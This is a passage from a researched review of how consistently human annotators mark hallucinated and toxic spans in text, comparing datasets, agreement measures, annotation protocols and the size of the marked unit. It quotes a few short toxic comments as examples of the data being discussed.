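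Annotators can also disagree about how to categorise plainer errors. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, had three people mark errors in 60 short texts that models had written from tables of election results. The annotators usually chose the same word but often labelled the error differently, and Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.62. In nine cases they disagreed about whether the error was a wrong word or an unsupported assumption about the context. They disagreed about whether there was an error at all in only one case.

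In *HalluVerse25* (2025), annotators saw an original sentence beside an edited version and decided what kind of hallucination, if any, the edit had introduced. Two native speakers per language, with 45 minutes of training, reached a kappa of 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. Not having to search for the error probably made the task easier, although the categories also differed from those Sundararajan and colleagues used.

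### Older results, including irrelevant text

The most detailed figures on irrelevant and repetitive text date from 2021 and concern models much weaker than today's. Dou, Forbes and colleagues introduced Scarecrow, a system in which crowdworkers marked problems in news-style paragraphs and chose among ten types, in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021). The paragraphs came from GPT-2, GPT-3, a news-writing model called Grover and human journalists. Workers had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a paid qualification task. They marked the smallest span that contained each problem, and the software extended every mark to whole words.

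Ten workers marked each paragraph because early trials had shown that a single worker was likely to miss a given problem. To measure agreement, the researchers compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. The F1 score was 0.50 for repetition, 0.46 for text that was unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicted it, 0.24 for mistakes in arithmetic, 0.16 for self-contradiction and 0.05 for facts that the worker knew to be wrong.

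Annotators agreed more on irrelevance than on factual errors, even though irrelevance may seem more a matter of opinion. This is probably because Scarecrow's workers had no source to check facts against. A reader can spot repetition from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to spot a false claim about a foreign politician. When one worker marked text as factually wrong, only 22% of that text got the same label from any of the other nine. For repetition the figure was 88%. Workers also had a separate label for claims they would need to look up, which would have taken some doubtful claims out of the factual error category.

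Comparing one worker with nine also gives higher scores than comparing two workers. Suppose each worker has a 0.3 probability of marking any given faulty word, independently of the others. Two workers compared with each other would have an F1 of 0.30. One worker compared with the combined marks of nine others would have an F1 of about 0.46, because the nine together would mark nearly every faulty word. Scarecrow's 0.50 for repetition could therefore be closer to 0.3 if measured between pairs, as in other studies.

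In *RAGTruth* (2024), two annotators checked each response against the passages the model had received, evidence that Scarecrow's workers lacked. Niu and colleagues report that the two were consistent on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans, and that a third review followed when they differed considerably. In the finished dataset, 43% of responses contained a hallucination. If both annotators flagged about that many, they would agree on 51% of responses by chance, and 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83. The span figure is harder to use because the paper's main text doesn't define what makes two spans consistent.

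A similar problem affects FavaBench, a set of about 1,000 detailed annotations. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) reports 75.1% agreement on which sentences contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. It calls these figures Cohen's kappa but prints them as percentages. A kappa of 0.75 would be good by most standards. But if 75.1% is raw agreement and each annotator marked errors in, say, 30% of sentences, kappa would be only about 0.41.

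### Which differences are real?

The table lists the main results. Where a row has two scores, they are in the same order as its units or measures.

| Dataset or study | Unit | Measure | Annotators per text | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, eleven languages | character | organisers' IoU (minimum 0.33) | 3 | Wikipedia | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Mu-SHROOM, Spanish | character | organisers' IoU (minimum 0.17) | 6 | Wikipedia | 0.51 |
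| Mu-SHROOM, Chinese | character | organisers' IoU | up to 6 | Wikipedia | 0.58 |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | character | organisers' IoU | up to 12 | Wikipedia | 0.49 |
| MisSpans, finished dataset | span | F1: identical spans; any overlap | 2 | paired real article | 0.70; 0.85 |
| *Real-World Summarization* | span | F1: overlap; overlap and same category | 2 | hotel description | 0.28 to 0.34; 0.11 to 0.20 |
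| Sundararajan and colleagues | type of error | Fleiss' kappa | 3 | data table | 0.62 |
| *HalluVerse25* | type of error | Cohen's kappa | 2 | original sentence | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| RAGTruth | response; span | consistency rate | 2 | retrieved passages or other input | 91.8%; 78.8% |
| FavaBench | sentence; type of error | unclear (kappa or raw agreement) | compared in pairs | outside knowledge | 75.1%; 60.3% |
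| Scarecrow, repetition | word | F1, one against nine | 10 | the paragraph itself | 0.50 |
| Scarecrow, wrong facts | word | F1, one against nine | 10 | worker's own knowledge | 0.05 |

Annotators of the Italian text in Mu-SHROOM scored 0.87, and the MisSpans annotators scored 0.85 under the lenient rule, but comparing these scores can't show which group agreed more. The Mu-SHROOM score is higher when annotators mark the same characters, and it can't fall below 0.33 with three annotators. The MisSpans score doesn't depend on boundaries and can fall to 0.

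Scoring differences can't explain the gap in agreement between MisSpans and the hotel summaries. The MisSpans annotators scored more than twice as high when their spans had to be identical as the hotel annotators did when spans only had to overlap. But the studies also differed in several other ways, and their effects can't be separated. The MisSpans annotators were linguists who had practised together, and they read stories with many deliberate falsehoods. The hotel annotators were crowdworkers who read advertisements and found no error in 58% of them.

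The eleven Mu-SHROOM languages with three annotators each had the same formula and instructions, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.87 means that people's marks matched more closely in some languages than in others. But one unusually strict person out of three could lower a language's score, so the difference doesn't show that errors are harder to locate in Czech than in Italian.

The drop in agreement from whole responses to spans in *RAGTruth* is harder to interpret. Two annotators who each find a different error in a response agree that it contains one, but they agree on neither span. Agreement should therefore drop somewhat as the unit gets smaller, even if nobody disputes a boundary. *MisSpans* shows the effect of boundaries more directly because it gives both a strict and a lenient score for the same spans.

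Access to evidence probably also matters a good deal. Scarecrow's workers had only their own knowledge and hardly agreed on factual errors, while annotators with a short, specific source usually agreed much more. But the studies also differed in their texts, annotators and scoring, and none had the same people mark the same errors with and without a source.

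## How well do annotators agree on which words are toxic?

Annotators usually agree only moderately on which words are toxic, and they have no reference page to check the words against. In most datasets, chance-corrected agreement on toxic spans is between about 0.5 and 0.65. It is about 0.8 in two datasets, one of programmers' comments on each other's code and one of short texts in Urdu. Some of the disagreement is about which words to mark, but much of it is about whether the text is toxic at all.

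### Insults in news comments

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the first English dataset of toxic spans, which was made for a competition. It drew on more than two million news-site comments released by the start-up Civil Comments when it closed in 2017. The organisers chose comments that at least three crowdworkers had rated and most had called toxic. New crowdworkers then highlighted the "toxic word sequences" in each comment, or ticked a box if the comment wasn't toxic or if they would have had to highlight all of it. The organisers planned on seven annotators per comment, but some comments had as few as two. A character counted as toxic if most of the comment's annotators had marked it.

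Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa over characters and averaged over comments, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000. Most toxic spans in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times.

The combined labels still contain odd results. The comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no span marked as toxic. Competitors also found comments in which annotators had marked an insult in one place but not in another. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one competitor's report, notes that the spans average 2.3 words but the longest has 176.

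A year later, some of the same researchers measured agreement more closely in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022). Three crowdworkers marked the toxic words in each of about 11,000 comments, and five marked a sample of 87. At least half of each comment's original raters had called it toxic. But all five new annotators found toxicity in only 31 of the 87, and a majority did in only 51. Average kappa was 0.65 on the 31 comments, 0.55 on the 51 and 0.48 on all 87.

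Most of that drop could come from disagreement about whether the comment is toxic. The published averages imply a kappa of about 0.40 for the 20 comments that three or four of the five annotators found toxic. An annotator who marks nothing has a kappa of 0 with anyone who marks something, so if four of the five mark a comment, four of the ten possible pairs score 0. If the other six pairs average 0.65, the average for the comment is 0.39. Two people who both find a comment toxic may agree about equally well on which words are toxic, regardless of how many others do.

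Even the 0.48 is probably too high. In the remaining 36 comments, at most two of five people found anything toxic, but the averages imply a kappa of about 0.38 for those comments. To get that figure, the researchers must have counted two people who both marked nothing as agreeing perfectly, although kappa is undefined in that case. Without such pairs, the average for all 87 comments would have been below 0.40.

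### Words that justify a label

*HateXplain* (2020), another early dataset, contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) notes that the dataset came without an agreement score for the highlighted words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for the words and 0.42 for the label. It also reports 0.62 for the words and 0.75 for the label in HateBRXplain, a similar dataset in which two experts marked 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

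Annotators agreed less on the label than on the words in *HateXplain*, but more on the label in the Brazilian dataset. The *HateXplain* annotators had to separate hate speech from merely offensive posts, while the Brazilian experts only had to decide whether a comment was offensive. The difference in label agreement is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find the toxic words.

Some of the *HateXplain* labels are also doubtful. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model disagreed with the human label. They found problems with the labels of 335 posts. For example, some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. The 335 posts alone make up 17% of the 1,922 test posts, and the researchers didn't review posts on which the model and the label agreed.

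The two early datasets also differ in what counts as a toxic word. To justify calling "Turkish people are selfish" hate speech, an annotator might highlight "Turkish people", because hate speech attacks a group. Someone looking for rude words might mark only "selfish". Schouten and colleagues tested a detector on comments from the competition. It scored an F1 of 0.64 when trained on other comments from the same collection, but 0.26 when trained on *HateXplain*. In the 2022 follow-up, a list of words that *HateXplain* annotators had highlighted did little better than random guessing (0.11 against 0.07), while a list taken from the follow-up's own spans scored 0.41. Some of this gap arises because news comments contain fewer attacks on ethnic groups and more ordinary insults. Still, a detector trained on one group's annotations may be of little use for finding the words another group considers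 toxic.

### When no single word is toxic

Some toxic texts contain no toxic words. One comment in the 2022 dataset reads, "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture." It disparages a group of people, but each word is harmless on its own. Researchers call this implicit toxicity, and annotators have handled it in two opposite ways.

When a comment's toxicity was implicit, the Civil Comments annotators were supposed to highlight nothing and tick a box. In the 2022 dataset, about 5,000 of the 11,000 comments had no toxic span. But a comment can also lack a span because two of its three annotators found it harmless, or because they each marked different words and no word had a majority. Schouten and colleagues note that readers can't tell disagreement from implicit toxicity using the combined labels. In the competition data, 6% of the training comments had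 no span, compared with 20% of the test comments. Since all these comments come from one source, implicit toxicity alone is unlikely to explain such different rates. The distinction also matters for detectors, because many competitors reported that their systems did extremely badly on comments without a span. The systems nearly always marked something.

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) let annotators mark the whole sentence instead. They collected new labels for 11,498 texts from five older datasets, including both early ones described above. Six students, chosen for their different backgrounds and trained in three rounds, labelled which group each text targeted and whether the text was toxic. Only three were still available to mark the spans. Alpha was 0.66 for the target group, 0.56 for toxicity and 0.55 for the spans.

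In a third of the toxic texts, the span was the entire sentence. Marking whole sentences can make agreement look very low. The students' instructions gave the example "We need to ignore the needs of disabled people", with "ignore" as the toxic word. If one student marked only that word and another marked all nine, MASI, the measure Atil and colleagues used to compare spans, would give a similarity of 1/9 × 2/3, or 0.07, although both students may object to the sentence for the same reason.

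The students marked spans only in texts already labeled toxic, which removed most of the disagreement over whether a text was toxic. The near-identical scores for spans and toxicity therefore don't mean that the two tasks are equally hard. Atil and colleagues cite the 0.55 from the 2022 follow-up as the earlier benchmark for spans, but that figure is a kappa over characters and leaves out the 36 comments that most annotators didn't find toxic, so the match is a coincidence.

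### Why two datasets score about 0.8

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) studied code review comments, which programmers write about each other's changes before a project accepts them. Two of the researchers marked the toxic words in 3,757 comments and reached an alpha of 0.81 over about 85,000 words. They marked exactly the same words in about three quarters of the comments and settled the other 928 by discussion.

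One likely reason is that the toxicity is explicit. In "Yeah that sucked, fixed done", there is only one obvious word to mark. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, show how much explicit vocabulary can help. They had two groups of experienced annotators rate the same 50 news comments. Agreement on whether a comment was profane was 0.59 in one group and 0.81 in the other, but agreement on whether it was toxic was only 0.27 and 0.40. The people and the comments were the same for both questions, so training can't explain the gap. (The group with at least five years' experience agreed less than the group with one year.)

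The code review annotators also saw only comments that earlier researchers had labelled toxic, and they assumed that the rest contained nothing to mark. The Civil Comments annotators were given comments labelled toxic too, but they could reject the label and often did. On comments where all five accepted it, their kappa was still only 0.65, so selecting toxic texts is probably not enough to produce a score of 0.81.

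Finally, the two annotators were colleagues who followed a detailed rubric from an earlier study of the same comments. People who work together may come to share a view of what counts as toxic, so their agreement doesn't show that an outsider would mark the same words. Researchers can also raise agreement after a first round of marking. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, three annotators marked the hateful words in each post. Their agreement was disappointing at first, but it rose after the researchers held more guidance sessions and had them mark the data again.

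The Urdu result is harder to explain. *MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 over words in 14,342 texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube. The high agreement can't come from selecting only toxic texts, because 46% of the texts weren't toxic. The texts average only seven to nine words, and most of the toxic ones contain a single span, which leaves annotators with few choices. Agreement may also be high because a few well-known insults make up most of the toxic spans. A detector should find such words easily, and the best one in the study scored an F1 of only 0.60. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the low score could also reflect how little Urdu text language models learn from and the language's two scripts. The paper's description of the annotation doesn't give the number of annotators, so it is hard to judge how far a small group's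 shared habits contributed.

| Dataset | Text | Annotators per text | Measure | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2021 competition | news comments | 2 to 7 | kappa, characters | 0.61; above 0.55 in larger samples |
| 2022 follow-up | news comments | 5 in the agreement sample | kappa, characters | 0.48; 0.65 if all five found toxicity |
| *HateXplain* | Twitter and Gab posts | 3 | alpha | 0.49 |
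| HateBRXplain | Instagram comments | 2 | alpha | 0.62 |
| TRuST | mixed, partly machine-written | 3 | alpha with MASI | 0.55 |
| *ToxiSpanSE* | code review comments | 2 | alpha, words | 0.81 |
| *MUTEX* | Urdu posts, news and YouTube | not stated | kappa, words | 0.82 |

### How identity and beliefs affect the judgement

If much of the disagreement is about whether a text is toxic, it matters who reads it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swear words or slurs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs on a standard questionnaire, the less racist they found these five posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative people also tended to find them less racist (−0.44).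 Race made a smaller difference. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants 3.59.

The pattern changed with the kind of text. Conservative participants tended to rate posts in African American English and posts with swear words as more toxic than liberals did. A second study, with 173 people rating 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. A company that recruits annotators of different races could therefore still get skewed labels if most of them hold similar beliefs.

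Automatic detectors can reproduce such a skew. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs. Wu and colleagues used Perspective's scores as their toxicity reward.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from members of the group a post targets with ratings from non-members. Three members and three non-members rated how toxic each post would be to the group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, 0.32 for Black people and for Asian people, 0.34 for Muslims and for Latinos, 0.40 for Mexicans, 0.41 for Jewish people and 0.47 for women. The paper calls all these scores moderate, but on Landis and Koch's scale the six scores of 0.40 or below are only fair.

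Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Non-members were more likely to call a post toxic, except in posts about Asian people, where they more often missed harm that members saw. When the researchers added an invented comment before and after a post for context, members and non-members disagreed less about posts on Black and Asian people but more about posts on the other six groups.

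An earlier study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), found the opposite pattern. African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group belonging to neither group rated the same 25,500 news comments. According to Dutta and colleagues' summary, the African American and LGBTQ raters found the comments more toxic than the control group did. The wording of the task may explain the difference. The 2022 raters judged whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion, while those in *ModelCitizens* judged its effect on a particular group. Raters outside that group had to guess the effect, and some may have preferred to overestimate it. The texts also differed, so neither study gives a general rule for correcting outsiders' ratings.

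Even so, most of the disagreement in the 2022 data was between people in the same group. Dutta and colleagues calculated an agreement score of 0.24 within the control group, 0.20 among the African American raters, and 0.18 between the two groups. Matching annotators to the people a text is about can change the average verdict, but most of the disagreement would remain.

These four studies collected ratings of whole texts, so they can't show whether people with different identities or beliefs would mark different words. But beliefs that change the rating also affect whether someone marks any words, because a person who finds a text harmless has nothing to mark.

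### Text written by language models

Most evidence on toxic spans comes from text written by people, such as news comments, social media posts and code reviews. TRuST is a partial exception, because about 40% of its test set consists of statements about minority groups that GPT-3, a model from 2020, generated for an earlier dataset called ToxiGen. Atil and colleagues give a single agreement score for all the texts, so we can't tell whether the students agreed more or less on the machine-written ones. The posts in *ModelCitizens* also come from ToxiGen, but its annotators didn't mark spans.

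Annotators could well agree less on a chatbot's toxic passages than on news comments. Obvious insults probably account for much of the agreement in the older datasets, and a chatbot trained not to swear or use slurs is more likely to offend through what it implies. ToxiGen also set out to produce implicit toxicity. However, the toxicity detectors that Atil and colleagues tested were about 20% more accurate on the GPT-3 texts than on those by people, so machine-written toxicity may be easier to recognise in some respects. Those detectors judged whole texts, though, and a text can be easy to recognise as toxic even when it contains no particular word to mark.

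## Do the instructions and the size of the marked unit change agreement?

The instructions and the size of the marked unit can both change agreement a good deal, but a higher score doesn't always mean better marks. Clear rules can help annotators find the same errors. Agreement can also rise because everyone marks more text, or because researchers use averages that hide the differences between annotators.

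### What a protocol has to settle

In the Eiffel Tower example, an annotator told to mark the smallest edit would highlight only "1899", while one told to mark the whole false claim would highlight "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". If researchers fix the units in advance, annotators only judge whether each one is true or false, so they can't disagree about its boundaries.

Researchers also have to decide what evidence annotators may use, how many kinds of error to distinguish, and how to select and train people. Published papers often leave these decisions out, as the survey of 64 human evaluations of hallucination by Schmidtová and colleagues shows:

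| Choice | Some of the options | Missing or unclear (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the judgement | free highlighting, labels for fixed units, a rating of the whole text | 2 |
| Written guidelines, such as how much to mark | smallest edit, whole claim | 18 |
| Evidence | the model's source text, outside knowledge | 11 |
| Error categories | one, two or several | 11 |
| Skills required of annotators | language, subject knowledge, a record of approved work | 19 |
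| Quality checks | training, trial runs, screening | 41 |

Only eight evaluations reported all ten items covered by the survey, and only six gave examples in their guidelines. The survey reports 27 evaluations without an agreement figure in its text, but 20 in its chart. Papers at ACL and EMNLP, two of the field's leading conferences, left out key details more often than papers elsewhere. Many conferences now use a checklist that includes providing the full instructions, but 14 of the 47 papers it covered didn't provide guidelines.

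Incomplete reporting extends beyond research on hallucination. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often described how annotators were recruited and how much text they covered, but frequently omitted training, adjudication and agreement scores, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. Reporting has improved over time, but when people extracted the same details from a sample of the papers, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.585, which suggests that many descriptions are hard to interpret.

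When guidelines leave room for judgment, annotators make different choices. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared pairs of annotators who had marked the same English answer in Mu-SHROOM. In 22% of the 6,280 pairs whose marks differed, one person's marks fell inside the other's and both people had marked the same number of separate spans. They had probably found the same errors but highlighted different amounts of the surrounding text, although the guidelines asked for as few characters as possible. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives similar examples from research papers, in which annotators noticed the same unsupported claim but marked different lengths of it.

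Adding categories gives annotators more to disagree about. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, two research assistants reviewed labels that experts had assigned. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the narrow type. Seeing the experts' labels probably raised all three scores. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes the same pattern for ratings, which vary more on a fine scale than when the choice is yes or no.

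### Changing only the instructions

Most comparisons of protocols also change the annotators or the texts. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) is an exception, as it varied the instructions and kept the task the same. Crowdworkers marked the words in a film review that revealed the reviewer's opinion, or the words in a quiz question that pointed to the answer. Three people marked each of the 100 reviews and 100 questions under each set of instructions.

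Some workers received only a vague request to mark the words that supported the answer. Others also saw four examples with either a few key words or complete phrases marked. A third group received a precise instruction to mark any word whose removal would make them less confident of the answer.

The precise test produced the shortest marks for both kinds of text, and it raised agreement for one of them. Examples didn't raise agreement, though longer examples led to longer marks. Asking for "parts" instead of "words" made no clear difference to the length of the marks. These workers were marking evidence rather than errors, so the effects may differ for hallucinations. Still, it seems plausible that annotators use an example to judge roughly how much to mark, and a test to decide whether to mark a particular word.

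Chiang and Lee also tried Amazon Mechanical Turk's quality filters. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of submissions for the quiz questions had nothing marked, although the researchers had warned in the instructions that they would reject blank work. Among workers with a rate above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but some still marked only the first word of a text or chose words apparently at random. A high approval rate is therefore a poor substitute for a qualification test on the actual task.

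The layout of a task can matter as well as its wording. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the structure of a labelling task affected the labels and the performance of models trained on them, possibly because annotators grew tired in the second half. An agreement score from a single version of a task can't reveal such an effect, because all the annotators worked under the same conditions.

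Researchers can use AI annotators to measure cheaply how much task design can affect agreement. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve task designs. Median kappa was 0.91 within a design but 0.76 between designs. A researcher who tried only one design would have seen the high agreement and missed the drop. The drop may be smaller for people, because the models' labels varied more across these designs than human labels had across five versions of a task.

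### Correcting the text instead of highlighting it

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Liu of *MisSpans*) asked people to correct errors instead of highlighting them. People edited the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM in a word processor that recorded every change, and any text they deleted counted as a hallucination. The researchers expected that having to produce a correct answer would keep people more attentive than scanning for errors.

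The study had 40 participants with an average age of about 23, 25 of whom had a background in computing. Each participant corrected 15 answers, which took about an hour. Half checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, which also listed its sources. Two people using Google and two using GPT-4o corrected each answer, which gave four versions to compare. Participants were instructed to preserve the original structure and style where possible, and not to copy and paste from either tool.

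Liu and colleagues then compared the deletions with the highlights Mu-SHROOM's annotators had made on the same answers. They counted tokens, small pieces of text such as words or characters.

| Measure | Rewriting | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement on tokens | 0.756 | 0.462 |
| Tokens per answer at the 50% threshold | 269.18 | 195.10 |
| Tokens per answer at the 75% threshold | 225.66 | 87.25 |
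| Tokens per answer marked by every annotator | 156.75 | 30.20 |

All the annotators deleted 58% of the tokens that at least half of them deleted, but all of them highlighted only 15% of the tokens that at least half highlighted. The choice between Google and GPT-4o had no significant effect on how long people took or how much they deleted. Participants without a computing background deleted about 25% more than the others, perhaps because many had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions.

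These differences are large, but the experiment can't show that rewriting caused them, because the participants were also new, had different tools and instructions, and numbered four per answer instead of up to six. If each person independently marked a wrong token with probability 0.8, all four would mark it 41% of the time and all six 26%. The smaller group could therefore explain some of the fivefold difference in the last row, but not most of it.

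The tools annotators use could matter more. Mu-SHROOM's annotators had to search Wikipedia, while Liu and colleagues chose Google and GPT-4o because these tools make facts easier to find. Two people who ask GPT-4o about the same claim may also get the same answer and make the same deletion, even if the answer is wrong. Separate agreement scores for the two tools would help to test this, but Liu and colleagues don't give them.

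The 0.462 for highlighting is also suspiciously low. Observed agreement counts a token that nobody marked as full agreement, and people told to mark as little as possible should leave many tokens unmarked. Pooled chance agreement on a yes-or-no label is never below 0.5, so at face value the highlighters agreed less often than chance would predict. This could be because the calculation used Mu-SHROOM's soft labels and left out text that had no label because nobody marked it. In that case, 0.462 and 0.756 would not measure the same thing. The paper also gives the average agreement for rewriting as 79.61% elsewhere, without explaining the difference.

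The token counts don't have this problem, but more deletions don't necessarily mean more errors found. One example question is about David Sandberg's first film as a director. The model's answer is *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, followed by a sentence about that film winning the top prize at Cannes. The participant replaced the title and year, then deleted the whole second sentence. The film did win the prize, but the sentence no longer belonged in the corrected answer. In the English translation, that sentence accounts for 21 of the 26 deleted words. Someone highlighting the smallest possible edit might have marked only the other five.

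Deleting whole sentences also makes agreement easier. If all four participants deleted an entire answer and wrote a new one, they would agree on every token, including the correct ones.

Liu and colleagues didn't have anyone check which method marked the right text across the 150 answers. They discuss in detail one answer about the films of the director Andrei Konchalovsky. The highlighters' majority label wrongly included the word for "producer", although Konchalovsky was one, and some highlighters overlooked a string of nonsense at the end. All four rewriters removed the nonsense, but one of them left in a film that the others had deleted as wrong. This suggests that rewriting helps with garbled text, because people can easily see that the whole passage must go even when it is hard to choose a boundary. A fairer test would randomly assign people from the same pool to highlight or rewrite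 the same answers, give them the same evidence, and have someone else check the passages on which the methods differ.

### Counting the same marks in larger units

Agreement can rise steeply even if nobody changes a single mark. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, studied systems that turn data into short texts, such as weather forecasts, phone descriptions and hockey reports. Three researchers on the project marked the errors in 240 texts from four systems. The paper calculates alpha for the individual tokens, for the number of errors in each text, and for each system's average number of errors. (It lists a fourth level, a label for how far each text summarised its data, but gives no score for it.)

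| Error type | Tokens | Errors per text | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.369 | 0.578 | 0.902 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.370 | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| Not checkable | 0.399 | 0.530 | 0.498 |
| Misleading | 0.020 | 0.033 | −0.072 |
| Other, such as bad grammar or irrelevant remarks | 0.342 | 0.710 | 0.871 |

Differences over where an error starts and ends explain part of the rise. If one annotator marks "5000 mAh" in a phone description and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they disagree about a token but both count one error. Annotators were also told to mark repeated content only once, which may have lowered token agreement further, because two people could easily mark different copies of the same mistake.

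Comparing error counts also hides disagreements, as whole-response labels do in *RAGTruth*, because annotators can reach the same count by marking different sentences. Alpha is also calculated differently for tokens and counts. For tokens, every mismatch in error type is equally bad, while for counts, the disagreement between one error and two is smaller than between one and five.

At system level, random differences between annotators largely cancel out across 60 texts. Two of the systems also had far more errors than the other two. Averaged over the five kinds of text, annotators found 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text for the best two systems, and 1.98 and 2.56 for the others. An alpha of 0.90 is good evidence that annotators can separate the first pair from the second, but it is little evidence of whether they could choose between the top two, which differ by 0.02 errors per text.

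Averaging doesn't help if annotators apply different standards. Someone who calls every exaggeration misleading will report more errors for every system than a lenient colleague will. This may be why agreement on misleading passages stayed near zero at all three levels. Annotators had to judge whether a passage was likely to give readers a wrong impression, as "used to be" might if the data didn't show a change. Misleading passages were probably also rare, which makes alpha unstable. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, found 35 of them in the same texts, compared with 284 incorrect facts.

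### One verdict or many small ones

Larger units are not always easier to agree on. They were in the results of Song and colleagues, but older studies of summaries found the opposite, because their annotators gave a single verdict on a long text instead of marking errors for someone else to add up.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) examined 44 papers in which people had evaluated summaries of 150 words or more. The evaluators gave one judgement of the whole summary in 37 of the papers and judged smaller units in only six. To compare the two approaches, the researchers collected both kinds of judgement on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and medical papers. For the clause-level judgements, three annotators decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses judged to be supported.

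On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the medical papers it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases. The medical comparison is more reliable because the overall story ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

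A smaller spread in scores doesn't prove that annotators agreed about which clauses were wrong. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and each annotator independently marks each clause as correct with probability 0.8. Their agreement on individual clauses would be no better than chance. Yet the standard deviation of their scores would be only 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 points, which is close to what Krishna and colleagues found. Averaging many small judgements could by itself produce most of the reduction in spread.

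A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence on the clauses themselves. The researchers planted errors in 50 clauses, left another 50 unchanged, and asked annotators which ones the story supported. Annotators were right 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the story didn't help. Even when the researchers chose the highlights by hand, accuracy was 92% and kappa 0.63. Most of the annotators they questioned said they still had to read the whole story.

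Judging clauses takes longer than giving one rating, but annotators may not need to judge every clause. When each annotator judged a random half, the scores ranked the summaries much as judgements of every clause did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). The standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%, about the increase expected from averaging half as many judgements.

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger difference in agreement between small and large units. Three freelancers who checked summaries of short stories sentence by sentence reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. When three of the researchers judged the same summaries as a whole, their kappa was 0.27 before they discussed their differences. The groups differed in more than the unit they judged, so the gap can't be attributed to the unit alone. Still, a single overlooked detail can reverse the verdict on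 a whole summary but changes only one of several sentence labels. The freelancers' high agreement also didn't mean they had found all the errors, as the next section explains.

### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on what the marks are for.

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or words | finding the exact text to correct, testing detectors that highlight errors | annotators choose different boundaries |
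| Sentences or clauses | checking a long text piece by piece | one sentence can contain several claims |
| Separate factual claims | measuring how much of an answer is true | the result depends on how someone splits the text |
| One verdict per answer | deciding whether to show an answer to a user | it doesn't locate the error, and long answers are hard to judge |
| Average per system | comparing models | it can't identify the errors in any one text |

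Belikova and Rykov point out that researchers can derive a verdict on a whole answer from marked spans, but can't tell from a verdict which words were wrong. A project with several uses in mind should therefore collect spans if it can afford them, then report agreement in the unit each use requires. A token-level alpha of 0.37 could be acceptable for comparing chatbots if the system averages were stable, but it would be too low for testing a detector on individual words.

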